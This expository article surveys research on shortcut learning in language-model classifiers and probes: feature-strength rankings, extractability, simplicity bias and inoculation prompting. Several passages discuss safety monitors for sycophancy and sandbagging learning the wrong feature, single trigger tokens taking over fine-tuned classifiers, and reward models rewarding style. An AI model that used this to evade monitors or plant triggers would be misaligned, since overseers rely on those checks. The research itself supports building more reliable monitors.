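Averaging log-odds gives a very confident cell a lot of weight. Suppose a classifier gives A's answer a probability of 99.9% in one cell and 40% in the other. The average probability is 70%, but the average log-odds are 3.3 nats, which corresponds to 96%. *D* would then indicate a clear win for A, even though the classifier leans towards B in the second cell. Such large gaps seem unusual, since the two cells differed by a median of 1.3 nats and a mean of 1.8.

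The researchers then gave each feature a strength *s*, such that

*D*(A, B) ≈ *s*(A) − *s*(B)

The strengths are a least-squares fit, meaning the values that minimize the sum of the squared errors, (*D*(A, B) − *s*(A) + *s*(B))², over the measured pairs. Elo ratings in chess work similarly. Each player has one number, and the gap between two players' numbers predicts how they will do against each other.

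Suppose a classifier trained on Spanish code and English prose gives X log-odds of +7 on Spanish prose and −5 on English code. Then *D*(language, code) = ½ (7 + 5) = 6 nats. If two more contests give *D*(code, hedging) = 3 and *D*(language, hedging) = 12, no set of strengths fits all three results exactly, because the first two imply that language should beat hedging by 6 + 3 = 9, not 12.

Least squares spreads this discrepancy over the three pairs. If every pair counts equally and the strengths sum to zero, each feature's strength is the sum of its margins against the others, divided by the number of features:

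- *s*(language) = (6 + 12)/3 = 6
- *s*(code) = (−6 + 3)/3 = −1
- *s*(hedging) = (−12 − 3)/3 = −5

| Pair (invented numbers) | Measured *D* | Difference in strength | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and code | 6 | 7 | −1 |
| Code and hedging | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Language and hedging | 12 | 11 | +1 |

Adding 5 to all three strengths would give 11, 4 and 0 without changing the predictions. Only the differences between strengths are meaningful, so the classifier may still use a feature with a strength of zero.

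A table of strengths may not be useful. If language beat code by 5 nats, code beat hedging by 5 and hedging beat language by 5, as in rock, paper, scissors, all three strengths would be zero and would not predict which feature wins in any pair.

### How well the strengths predict

To test the strengths, the researchers left out one pair of features at a time, fitted the strengths to the other pairs, and predicted the missing result. In the invented example, the fit without the language and hedging pair predicts the right winner, but by 9 nats instead of the measured 12.

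| Test | Fine-tuning | Probing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in *D* explained for left-out pairs (R²) | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Correct winner for left-out pairs | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| If A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C | 98.4% | 99.7% |

Ranking features by strength therefore gave the wrong winner in about 50 of the 663 pairs for fine-tuning and about 23 for probing. If the winners were random, the last row would be close to 50%, so the results mostly fit a single ranking. A researcher could probably place a new feature on the scale by testing it against a few of the 37 features instead of all of them.

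At large differences, the measured values bend slightly away from the linear fit, especially for the probe, perhaps because *D* has a practical upper limit.

In decisive contests, the margin was often 5 to 20 nats for the probe and 10 to 30 nats for the fine-tuned model. A margin of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to 1. The margins depend partly on the training procedure, because more training keeps pushing a classifier's probabilities towards 0 and 1 when it can separate the training data perfectly. A 10-nat margin for a fine-tuned model is therefore not directly comparable with one for a probe.

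The researchers also checked whether other properties of the text could explain which feature the classifier followed. Length scored 0.53 as a predictor, and topic and paragraph layout each scored 0.50, where 0.5 is chance. A predictor that used only the words in the passages, ignoring their order, scored about 0.67. The researchers attributed this to pairs such as Spanish and English, or code and prose, whose vocabularies differ a lot.

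Vocabulary is not really a rival explanation in those cases, since nobody can write in Spanish without Spanish words. But when the classifier follows language over the other feature, it may be responding to a few very common Spanish words rather than to the language of the passage as a whole, and the two held-out cells are not enough to tell which.

### Strong and weak features

Leetspeak and language are among the strongest features, and both are visible throughout a passage. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and AI self-reference are among the weakest, though harmful advice is stronger in a larger model.

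This ordering is a problem for developers of safety monitors. Suppose a developer wants to detect sycophancy, but the chatbot that supplies the examples is sycophantic only when it recognises that a user is seeking validation. A classifier trained on those examples may learn to detect validation-seeking users instead, and would then miss sycophantic replies to everyone else. A similar problem arises with sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. If developers have no natural examples and have to make some, a classifier may learn to recognise how the examples were made. The study did not test either case, but the low strength of sycophancy makes the first failure more likely.

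Fine-tuning and probing rank the features differently. Across the 37 features, the rank correlation between the two sets of strengths was 0.63, where 1 means an identical order. Across individual pairs, the correlation between the two methods' margins was 0.52. In an earlier round with only 21 features, the figure was 0.87. The researchers then added more triggers and safety-related features, and the methods disagree most on these.

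Fine-tuned classifiers follow triggers in particular more than the triggers' effect on the model's average activations would suggest. In an experiment in *LoRA Users Beware*, a single date token was enough to control nearly all of a fine-tuned classifier's predictions. The training data linked the token, inserted at a random position, to one of two classes. When every test passage contained the token, the classifier assigned 24,686 of 25,000 passages to that class, compared with 14,003 for the base model. When the training data instead linked a token to the other class, the classifier assigned 24,488 passages to that class, up from 10,997.

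Much of the disagreement between the methods seems to come from where the probe reads the model. Answer-token probes on three other models gave rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.89 with the fine-tuning ranking for Qwen3-1.7B, while passage probes on those models gave only 0.65 to 0.71. A word that appears once may barely change an average over the whole passage, but the model can still carry information about it forward to the point where it answers.

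Probe strengths also vary with the layer, or stage of the model's computation, that the probe reads. Language is relatively strong in the early layers, falls sharply in the middle ones and is strongest near the end. Arguing for a position is weak in the early and late layers but near the top in the middle ones. Lying, sycophancy and AI self-reference stay near the bottom throughout.

A feature's strength therefore depends on the model and the training method as well as the feature itself. A model may still encode a weak feature, such as lying, quite well.

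### Other models and other kinds of training

The rankings would be of little use if they applied only to one small model answering X or Y. To check this, the researchers ran 100 pairs, covering all 37 features, on four more models. The probe rankings were almost identical to the one for Qwen3-1.7B, and the fine-tuning rankings were similar:

| Model | Rank correlation for probing | Rank correlation for fine-tuning |
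|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.98–0.99 | 0.92 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.98–0.99 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98–0.99 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.98–0.99 | 0.82 |

OLMo was trained on a different dataset from the original model, and Llama comes from a different family and uses a different tokenizer. Qwen3-32B is about 19 times the size of the original model. The fine-tuning figures have wide margins of error because they are based on only 100 pairs.

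The form of the question made little difference either. The winners were largely the same when the researchers replaced X and Y with M and N or with yes and no, let the model answer in its own words, or trained it to output a number. Putting the passage and question into a chat format left the winner unchanged in 91 of 100 pairs. Most of the other nine were near ties or involved the random string.

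A more demanding test replaced the labels with behaviour. A model might learn to reply cheerfully to Spanish code and gloomily to English prose, instead of answering X to one and Y to the other. If it then replies cheerfully to Spanish prose, it is following language. The researchers also trained models to switch between truthful and lying replies, and between sycophantic and candid ones. In pairs where one feature was clearly stronger, the behaviour always followed the same feature as the labels had.

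They scored how consistently the behaviour followed the feature the label classifier picked, on a scale from −1 to +1, where +1 means it always did and 0 means no relation. The average was +0.80, equivalent to following that feature 90% of the time. Results for safety-related behaviours were more mixed, at +0.83 for refusing requests, +0.60 for caution and +0.56 for disclosure.

Two further tests used preferences between replies, which developers commonly use to train chatbots. The first used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. The same features won as in fine-tuning on example replies, with nearly the same score (+0.80 compared with +0.81). In the second test, the researchers trained a reward model, which learns to score replies so that developers can train another model on the scores. When the better replies in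 its training data also had a particular style, the style features that won the labelling contests also affected the reward model's scores. A chatbot trained on those scores could then learn the style instead of the quality.

Most of these extensions used the earlier set of 21 features, and the behaviour and DPO results come from pairs in which one feature was clearly stronger. These results are good evidence that a large gap in strength persists when the task changes, but they hardly test pairs of similar strength, or the triggers and safety features on which fine-tuning and probing disagree.

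The weakest evidence concerns in-context learning, where the model sees labelled examples in its prompt and its weights do not change. Over 32 pairs, the in-context ranking had a rank correlation of about 0.63 with the fine-tuning ranking, similar to the passage probe's. But the margins were roughly a sixth as large, and a model of this size can barely classify from examples in a prompt.

### When the winner depends on the pairing

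The formula *s*(A) − *s*(B) contains nothing about which values of the two features go together. It therefore predicts the same margin for training on the diagonal as for training on the antidiagonal. For most pairs the results are indeed similar, but fine-tuned models sometimes follow a different feature when the pairing changes. The clearest example involves confidence and mood, which is not one of the 37 features in the main list:

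| One class | Other class | What the fine-tuned model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and happy | Hedged and sad | Mood |
| Confident and sad | Hedged and happy | Confidence |

Any strengths assigned to mood and confidence will predict the wrong winner in one of these rows or a tie in both. Averaging the two results can hide the disagreement. If mood won by 4 nats in the first row and lost by 4 in the second, the average would be zero, which would look like a tie even though each row had a clear winner.

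The researchers found similar reversals between sycophancy and parenthetical asides, between sycophancy and hedging, and between arguing for a position and a trigger string. Reversals usually occurred when the two features were correlated in the model's activations, but some correlated pairs showed no large difference, and the researchers could not work out what determines whether a pair reverses. Probes were almost unaffected, which suggests that the reversals depend on what happens during fine-tuning, not only on the activations the model starts with.

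Overlap between features is therefore at best a rough warning sign. *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) tests whether a simple measure of a model's representations can diagnose reliance on a shortcut. It uses fine-tuned versions of two small models, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B, with two planted shortcuts in a sentiment task and one natural shortcut in MNLI. Any such measure is worth testing in both orientations, because reversing the orientation can change which of the two features the classifier follows.

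An experimenter can always build the second training set, but someone with flawed real data usually cannot. If every sycophantic reply in a collection happens to contain parenthetical asides, the trainer has only that pairing. A strength calculated from both orientations may then wrongly predict which feature a classifier trained on that data will follow.

### Near ties and collapsed classifiers

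When two features were about equally strong, fine-tuned models often neither used both nor became unsure when the features conflicted. In about 40% of these training runs, the model collapsed to giving the same answer to nearly every input, with high confidence. Its accuracy was no better than chance, although either feature alone was enough to label every training passage correctly. In other cases, retraining on the same data changed which feature the model learned. McCoy, Min and Linzen found similar variation among BERT models trained on the same sentence pairs.

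The feature difference cannot reveal a collapse, because it subtracts the log-odds in one cell from those in the other. The table below shows this with invented numbers for a classifier trained to label Spanish code X and English prose Y:

| What the classifier does | Log-odds of X on Spanish prose | Log-odds of X on English code | *D*(language, code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows language | +6 | −6 | +6 |
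| Follows code | −6 | +6 | −6 |
| Answers X only if both features are present | −6 | −6 | 0 |
| Answers X if either feature is present | +6 | +6 | 0 |
| Always answers X | +6 | +6 | 0 |
| Is unsure when the features conflict | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Four quite different classifiers have a feature difference of zero. An average over several runs can also be zero if half of them follow language and half follow code. Looking at the two held-out cells separately helps, but it does not distinguish a classifier that always answers X from one that answers X when either feature is present. To distinguish them, the experimenter needs fresh passages of English prose, which have neither feature and which only the second classifier will label correctly.

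A gap of 15 nats between two features predicts fairly reliably which one the next fine-tuned model will follow. A gap close to zero means the result will be unpredictable, and is not evidence that the model will weigh the two features equally. Collapses and reversals may help explain why strengths predict fine-tuning less well than probing.

### Six features at once

Natural data rarely contain just two correlated features. The Spanish code in the running example might also be longer, less formal and full of numbers. The researchers therefore tried a version with six correlated features in a one-hot design, with one of the six present at a time. The agreement between probes and fine-tuned models partly broke down, in a way that depended on the probe's layer. The ranking from the two-feature experiments did not carry over to six features in any simple way.

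Testing features in pairs doesn't show how they combine. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that language has a strength of 6 and that formality, jargon and dense numbers each have a strength of 3, so language beats each of the others by 3 nats. Now suppose that all four predict the label in training, and that a test passage has the language that goes with X but the formality, jargon and numbers that go with Y. A classifier might answer X because language is the strongest single feature, or Y because the other three together outweigh it. Both answers are compatible with the same four strengths, so a trainer would have to test that combination directly.

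## Why one feature wins over another

Feature strengths predict which of two features a classifier will follow, but they do not explain why language beats code. Most explanations researchers have proposed concern how easily a model can pick up each feature. Their definitions of ease differ, and some explanations fit probes much better than fine-tuned models.

### Extractability

BERT's failure on HANS raised the question of why a language model relies on one feature over another. Probes could recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations more than 90% of the time, yet after fine-tuning on MNLI, BERT matched words instead. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) suspected that a model may encode two features but learn to detect one of them far more easily. They called this ease "extractability" and measured it by minimum description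 length (MDL).

A feature's description length is the total number of bits a sender needs to transmit its labels to a receiver when both already have the passages. The sender transmits the first few labels in full. Both sides then train the same classifier on those labels and use its predictions to shorten the next batch. A label to which the classifier gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is 1 bit at 50% and about 0.014 bits at 99%. Both sides retrain on all the labels sent so far before each later batch. If the classifier learns the feature from few labels, the later labels take almost no bits and the total is low. Two features that a classifier eventually detects with 99% accuracy can therefore have very different description lengths.

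Lovering and colleagues updated all the model's weights when measuring a feature's extractability. Their measure is therefore closer to how quickly the model would learn that feature alone during fine-tuning than to how well a probe could detect it from the original activations.

The researchers also varied the evidence against the shortcut. Each training set began fully confounded, with both features in every positive example and neither in any negative one. They then replaced some of the examples with shortcut-only examples, which have the shortcut but not the intended feature and are labeled negative. The rate of shortcut-only examples is their share of the training set.

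In a preliminary test, a small network classified sequences of ten numbers after training on 200,000 of them. The shortcut was always the presence of the number 2:

| Intended feature | Its description length (thousands of bits) | Shortcut's description length (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| It begins with a repeated number | 175.74 | 0.42 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are equal | 242.20 | 0.37 |
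| The first and last numbers are equal | 397.64 | 0.37 |

When the intended feature was the presence of a 1, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples were shortcut-only. When it had to compare the first and last numbers, it kept relying on the shortcut even when a large share of the examples were shortcut-only.

In the main experiments, five language models learned to judge whether sentences were grammatical. Each of 20 feature pairs combined an intended feature, a rule of grammar such as subject-verb agreement, with a shortcut, such as sentence length or the presence of certain words. For each pair, the researchers found the lowest rate of shortcut-only examples at which the model became almost perfect. They compared this rate with relative extractability, the shortcut's description length divided by the intended feature's. A higher ratio means the intended feature is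 easier to learn relative to the shortcut.

| Model | Rank correlation between relative extractability and the evidence needed |
|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 |
| T5 | −0.67 |
| LSTM (an older kind of network) with pretrained word vectors | −0.58 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 |

The correlations are negative because models needed less evidence to adopt an intended feature when it was easier to extract. When the intended feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, models relied on it even in the fully confounded case, which has no shortcut-only examples. BERT and T5 could learn the intended feature in all 20 pairs when trained on it in isolation, so an inability to learn it doesn't explain why they relied on shortcuts.

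Lovering and colleagues caution that they did not establish causation, because they compared different features, and features that differ in extractability differ in other ways too. They suggest training a model on an intermediate task, such as parsing sentences, to make grammar more extractable, and then checking whether the model needs less evidence.

The language tests also left out sentences with the intended feature but not the shortcut, because the researchers found them hard to write. A model that labels a sentence "grammatical" only when it has both features would pass all the remaining tests. The number task did include the missing combination, and some networks that detected the intended feature alongside the shortcut failed to detect it without the shortcut. The "evidence needed" may therefore be what it takes to stop a model from relying on the shortcut alone, which is less than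 it would take to make the model ignore the shortcut.

The pattern also appears outside ordinary fine-tuning. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) found significant correlations of the same kind when they trained language models by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs instead of supplying correct ones.

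### Simplicity bias

Extractability is a version of an older idea called simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules even when more complex ones fit the data equally well. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which Harshay Shah and colleagues joined pictures of handwritten digits to photographs, always pairing a 0 with a car and a 1 with a truck. The networks they trained relied entirely on the digit, and swapping the photograph made no difference. Larger networks and several standard remedies did not help.

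If "simple" just means "whatever the network learned", simplicity bias explains nothing. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a definition that makes predictions in advance. They treat training as a search for the rule *p* with the lowest total cost,

*L*(*p*) + *N* · *d*(*p*)

where *L*(*p*) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, *N* is the number of training examples and *d*(*p*) is the average number of bits per example that the rule wastes by predicting labels imperfectly.

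Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe plus 0.2 extra bits per example, while the intended rule takes 500 bits to describe and no extra bits per example. The shortcut has the smaller total up to 2,000 examples, where its extra bits reach 400, and the intended rule has the smaller total beyond that. In a fully confounded training set, neither rule needs extra bits, so the shortcut's total stays 400 bits smaller however many examples the trainer adds.

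Marty and colleagues tested the formula on images of coloured digits, where a network had to decide whether the digit was smaller or greater than five. Colour was an easy but unreliable clue. In other versions, the images carried watermarks that were reliable in training but took many examples to learn. The researchers estimated each rule's description length from how quickly a network learned it when no other feature predicted the label. They calculated how many examples the network should need before it switched features, and these predictions had a correlation of 0.976 with the observed switches. However, the networks switched gradually, while the formula implies a sudden change.

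More data did not always help. In the watermark experiments, networks relied most on the digit's shape at intermediate amounts of data. With more data, they could learn the watermarks, which would fail on images from a new source.

These networks started from random weights. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining shortens the description of rules that draw on what a model already knows. If so, a rule that separates Spanish from English would have a short description for a model that has already read a lot of both, because fine-tuning would only have to connect a distinction the model already makes to the letters X and Y. They did not test this on language models.

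### Predictivity and availability

Testing whether a model follows a feature because the feature is easy to detect requires making it easier to detect without changing how well it predicts the label. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues did this with artificial data in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023). They define a feature's predictivity as the probability that it indicates the right label, and its availability as how easily a model can extract and use it, regardless of how predictive it is.

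Each example starts with a label *y*, either +1 or −1, and two numbers, *z*ₛ for the shortcut and *z*꜀ for the intended feature. Each number comes from a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean *y*μ, so its sign usually matches the label. The larger μ is, the more often it does. A μ of about 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.9. The researchers then embed both numbers in an input of 100 numbers:

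*x* = αₛ*w*ₛ*z*ₛ + α꜀*w*꜀*z*꜀

Here *w*ₛ and *w*꜀ are random unit vectors. Raising αₛ makes the shortcut take up more of the input but does not change its sign, so the shortcut stays equally predictive. Passing a feature through random nonlinear layers before adding it can also make it less available.

When neither feature predicts the label perfectly, some reliance on the shortcut can be justified. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured shortcut bias as a trained model's reliance on the shortcut minus the best possible classifier's reliance on it. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks favoured the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they favoured the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the intended feature. Deeper networks were more biased.

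Linear networks showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, was enough to produce one. The researchers also proved a version of this result for idealised, very wide networks. In these networks, rescaling a feature can make a ReLU network more sensitive to one feature than the other, but not a linear network. If two features are equally predictive, the ReLU network always favours the more available one. Otherwise, it is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product αμ, so extra availability can make up for lower predictivity. The proof uses several approximations, and the difference between the features appears only in the ninth derivative of their sensitivity measure. It establishes the direction of the bias but gives little information about its size.

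Changing a feature's availability also changed how networks classified more natural images. Hermann and colleagues trained an image classifier on Waterbirds, a set of images where water birds mostly appear over water and land birds over land. Removing patches or colour from the background made the classifier more accurate on birds in the wrong habitat. This is the causal evidence that the grammar experiments lacked, although it comes from an image classifier rather than a language model.

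A feature's availability can be measured before training begins. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found that a probe could read colour most easily from an untrained image network, followed by shape and then texture. When two of these features both predicted the label perfectly, the trained network preferentially encoded the one that had been easier to read before training. In a separate task with strings of ones and zeros, a network preferred an easy feature that was right 80% of the time to a hard one that was right 90% of the time.

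### Shortcuts and the neural tangent kernel

One explanation for why a more available feature wins, even though training could in principle use both, is that the network learns it faster. When a training step corrects the network's output on one passage, it also shifts the output on others. The neural tangent kernel gives the size of this shift for any two inputs, and it is large when the network treats them as similar.

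The kernel's values for every pair of training inputs form a matrix. An eigenvector of this matrix is a pattern of outputs that training can adjust without disturbing the other patterns, and its eigenvalue λ determines how fast training adjusts it. In an infinitely wide network trained on squared error, the share of the error that remains along a pattern after time *t* is e^(−ηλ*t*), where η is the learning rate. When η*t* = 0.5, 0.7% of the error remains along a pattern with λ = 10, and 61% remains along a pattern with λ = 1. An eigenfunction is the counterpart of an eigenvector for a whole distribution of inputs instead of a fixed list.

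Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) argue in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that shortcuts correspond to the eigenfunctions of the neural tangent kernel with the largest eigenvalues. They studied linear networks on clustered data. In Waterbirds, for example, birds shown against their usual background form larger clusters than birds shown in the wrong habitat. Directions that point towards large clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them sooner.

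Lim and colleagues show that a network often doesn't catch up on the features it learns later, so the earlier ones remain more important when training ends. For clusters with variance σ² whose centres lie in perpendicular directions at distance 1 from the origin, the finished network gives the direction of a cluster containing a share π of the data a weight of size π/(σ² + π). Larger clusters dominate only because examples within each cluster vary. With σ² = 1, a cluster containing 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.31 and one containing 5% gets 0.05. With σ² = 0.001, the weights are 0.998 and 0.980.

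This result is also relevant to a rival explanation, max-margin bias, the tendency of training to place the boundary between classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. Lim and colleagues considered a penalty on large outputs that counteracts this tendency. Even when the penalty was very strong, the linear network still favoured the shortcut, so max-margin bias cannot be the only cause.

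The researchers tested the account on a standard image network by comparing the true labels with labels based on the shortcut, in Waterbirds and in a collection of celebrity faces. The shortcut labels aligned better with the top eigenfunctions. But the researchers had chosen these labels by looking at the network's predictions, so this does not show that they could have used the kernel to identify the shortcut beforehand. In a better test, they planted a patch in the corner of an image and found that enlarging it from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels increased its alignment with the top eigenfunctions.

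The account depends on shortcut examples outnumbering the exceptions, but a fully confounded set has no exceptions. Spanish code and English prose form only two clusters, which a linear network separates along one main direction that mixes language with code. The activations, not the cluster sizes, can determine which feature dominates that mixture.

### Why probes follow the larger activation difference

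Take a passage's activations averaged over its tokens. Suppose that being in Spanish instead of English shifts this average by a vector *u*, and that containing code instead of prose shifts it by *v*. If *m* is the centre of the grid, the four cells have these means:

| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| **Spanish** | *m* + *u*/2 + *v*/2 | *m* + *u*/2 − *v*/2 |
| **English** | *m* − *u*/2 + *v*/2 | *m* − *u*/2 − *v*/2 |

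The length of *u*, written |*u*|, is the activation footprint of language, and |*v*| is that of code. The researchers who introduced feature strength used a strongly regularised probe, meaning that its training penalises large weights. Such a probe points roughly along the difference between the means of the two training classes. For Spanish code and English prose, that difference is

(*m* + *u*/2 + *v*/2) − (*m* − *u*/2 − *v*/2) = *u* + *v*

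The boundary passes through *m*, halfway between the classes, so the probe gives a passage with activations *x* the score (*x* − *m*) · (*u* + *v*). A positive score means X. The average passage of Spanish prose therefore scores

½(*u* − *v*) · (*u* + *v*) = ½(|*u*|² + *u*·*v* − *v*·*u* − |*v*|²) = ½(|*u*|² − |*v*|²)

The cross terms, *u*·*v* and −*v*·*u*, cancel even if the two features overlap in the activations. If |*u*| = 3 and |*v*| = 2, Spanish prose scores ½(9 − 4) = 2.5. English code lies on the opposite side of *m* and scores −2.5. The probe labels Spanish prose X and English code Y, so it sorts by language.

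Training on the antidiagonal, with Spanish prose as X and English code as Y, gives a probe that points along *u* − *v*. Spanish code scores ½(*u* + *v*) · (*u* − *v*), which is again 2.5, so changing the pairing cannot change which feature wins.

It can still change the margin in nats, because training also scales the probe to fit the labels. Suppose *u*·*v* = 3. The average training passage labelled X then scores ½|*u* + *v*|² = 9.5 on the diagonal but only ½|*u* − *v*|² = 3.5 on the antidiagonal. If both probes are equally confident on their training passages after training, a held-out score of 2.5 will give a larger margin on the antidiagonal.

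A transitive ranking follows from the same formula. Give each feature a strength equal to half its squared length, and add hedging with a length of 1:

| Feature | Length | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4.5 |
| Code | 2 | 2.0 |
| Hedging | 1 | 0.5 |

Language beats code by 2.5, code beats hedging by 1.5, and language beats hedging by 4, the sum of the other two margins. The three features cannot form a cycle in which hedging beats language, because that would require a vector to be longer than itself.

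For probes, transitivity and indifference to the pairing are largely built into the method, so the fact that 99.7% of the probe results were transitive is weak evidence that the model itself ranks features. The experiments do test whether a feature has about the same footprint whichever other feature it competes with. It mostly does, since the strengths explained 85% of the variation in left-out pairs.

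The features do not even have to combine by simple addition. Suppose Spanish code and English prose each have an extra shift *k*, and the other two cells have a shift of −*k*. On the diagonal, this changes the score of both held-out cells by −2*k* · (*u* + *v*). The change cancels in the feature difference *D*, which is half the gap between the two cells, but it would make one cell more decisive than the other. The researchers tried to predict which cell from the features' strengths and their overlap in the activations, but neither helped.

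Measured footprints fit the derivation well. Even odd features such as the random string, capitals and leetspeak had about the probe strength predicted from their footprints. The fit is not exact, partly because strength grows with the square of the footprint, which makes the relationship nonlinear, and partly because a real probe does not point exactly along the difference between the means.

A linear probe favours features with large footprints, whereas Hermann and colleagues found little such bias in linear networks. The results differ because of the training data. The features in Hermann and colleagues' experiments predicted the labels imperfectly, so one linear rule fitted best. If an experimenter amplifies a feature tenfold, training can divide its weight by ten and arrive at the same rule. The probe is trained on a confounded set, where many linear rules separate the classes perfectly,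 and the penalty on large weights determines which one it learns. A feature with a large footprint needs only small weights, so the penalty favours it.

This suggests that removing differences in scale should make a probe less dependent on large features. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports such an effect from whitening, which transforms the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. Whitening the activations before training made probes more robust on several benchmarks and required no information about the shortcut. The cross terms in the derivation still cancel after whitening, but the lengths change, so a different feature may win.

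### Where fine-tuning departs from the geometry

Footprints predict the results of fine-tuning much less well, especially for planted triggers, which fine-tuned models favour.

Averaging explains part of this. If a trigger shifts the activations at one token in a 200-token passage by 20 units, the average moves by only 0.1. A stylistic feature that shifts every token by 1 unit in the same direction moves the average by 1, which makes it 10 times as strong as the trigger for a probe. (In a real model, the trigger would also affect later tokens somewhat.) A fine-tuned model doesn't have to work from the average. It can learn to detect the trigger and use attention, which draws on earlier tokens, to carry that information to the point where it answers.

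The measurements support this. Footprints measured at the answer token, the last token of the prompt, had a rank correlation of 0.85 with fine-tuning strength, compared with 0.63 for footprints averaged over the passage. But even the answer-token footprints were measured before fine-tuning, which can enlarge a feature that started out small.

The order in which a model learns features may also matter. With the usual loss for classifiers, the training signal from an example is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct label. This factor is 0.5 when the model is guessing and 0.007 once it favours the correct label by 5 nats. If the model reaches that point using one feature, the training signal for the other is about a seventy-fifth of what it was at the start. Researchers call this effect gradient starvation. It could favour triggers, since a fixed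 string may be quick to learn once the model attends to it. This is a conjecture, and the feature-strength researchers could not determine why fine-tuning favours triggers.

Extractability might explain the fine-tuning results better than footprints do, because Lovering and colleagues measured it by training the whole model. The feature-strength researchers compared their rankings with activation differences rather than description lengths, so they did not test this.

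Footprints also depend on the layer. In the middle layers, the strength of language falls and the strength of arguing for a position rises, which fits the idea that those layers represent more abstract properties of a text. Code weakens between the early and late layers, and the strengths of harmful advice and refusal vary in the middle layers. Two probes trained on the same passages but at different layers can therefore follow different features. Fine-tuning changes all the layers together, so the lengths of *u* and *v* at any one layer cannot determine its result.

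The reversals between diagonal and antidiagonal, such as the one for mood and confidence, remain unexplained. Overlap between features may contribute. In the example where *u*·*v* = 3, the training classes are much further apart on the diagonal than on the antidiagonal, which could change what fine-tuning learns first. However, some pairs with overlapping features do not reverse.

No measurement of the starting model can fully predict which feature wins when two are nearly tied, because retraining on the same passages can change the winner. The footprints and description lengths are the same in both runs, so the outcome must depend on chance events during training, such as the order of the examples.

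## Changing the winner with prompts and added examples

Retraining alone may change which feature a model relies on when two are nearly tied, but if one is far ahead, the trainer has to change the training prompt or the examples to get a different winner.

### Naming the intended feature

The simplest change is to tell the model what the labels mean. The standard prompt in the feature-strength experiments said only that a passage belonged to category X or Y. In another experiment, the researchers told the model to classify the passage by one feature, "ignoring every other property of the text", and defined both labels in terms of that feature. For dense numbers, X meant text with several concrete figures, such as measurements or dates, and Y meant text with almost none. They did this for both features in each of the 663 pairs, which gave 1,326 conditions, and compared the results with those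 from a neutral prompt with the same structure.

Fine-tuned models moved towards the named feature in the large majority of conditions. They usually did so even when the named feature had been losing, which is the case a trainer cares about. But a model can move towards a feature and still not follow it. For example, a feature that trailed by 20 nats and gained 5 would still trail by 15.

Some of the strongest features scored lower when the prompt named them. Leetspeak was already winning by so much that its score could not rise much further. Some of these drops may also be due to chance, since extreme scores tend to be less extreme when measured again.

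Naming barely affected probes. The instruction came before the passage, so it could have influenced how the model processed every word, but the activations on the passage hardly changed, either on average or at individual tokens. The instruction changes the fine-tuned model's answer without much changing how the model represents the passage, and that representation is a passage probe's only input.

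### Inoculation prompting

In a related method called inoculation prompting, the trainer instead adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the behaviour the model should not learn, then removes it when the model is in use. Two teams developed the method at the same time.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested it on two features that always occurred together. They took school mathematics problems and rewrote all the answers in Spanish and in capital letters. A model fine-tuned on these answers normally picks up both habits. The researchers then trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B with an instruction to respond in Spanish and another with an instruction to write in capitals. They tested the copies without those instructions, once with a standard "helpful assistant" prompt and once with an added request to be concise:

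| Instruction during training | English in capitals (standard, concise) | Spanish without capitals (standard, concise) |
|---|---|---|
| Respond in Spanish | 35%, 75% | 4%, 0% |
| Write in capitals | 0%, 0% | 100%, 96% |
| Neutral | 1%, 2% | 3%, 0% |

Each copy tended to learn the habit its instruction did not mention. The effect was much less reliable for capitals than for Spanish, and a small change to the test prompt more than doubled it. In GPT-4.1, the instruction about Spanish also weakened the habit of writing in capitals.

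The method works because training changes a model most where the model gives the training answers low probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers in Spanish 1% of the time after a neutral prompt and 95% of the time when told to. The language of a Spanish answer then adds −ln 0.01 = 4.6 nats to the training loss after the neutral prompt, but only −ln 0.95 = 0.05 nats after the instruction. The instruction doesn't change the probability of the capitals, so most of the training goes into learning them. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes this as explaining away, since the update to the model does not have to account for unwanted behaviour that the prompt already explains.

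Tan and colleagues tested this account by giving a prompt a new meaning. They first trained a model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". They then fine-tuned it on Spanish answers in capitals. Putting "You are Bob" in the training prompts suppressed Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction did. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals. In a similar experiment with German, the persona prompt had a protective effect only if the model had first learned what it meant.

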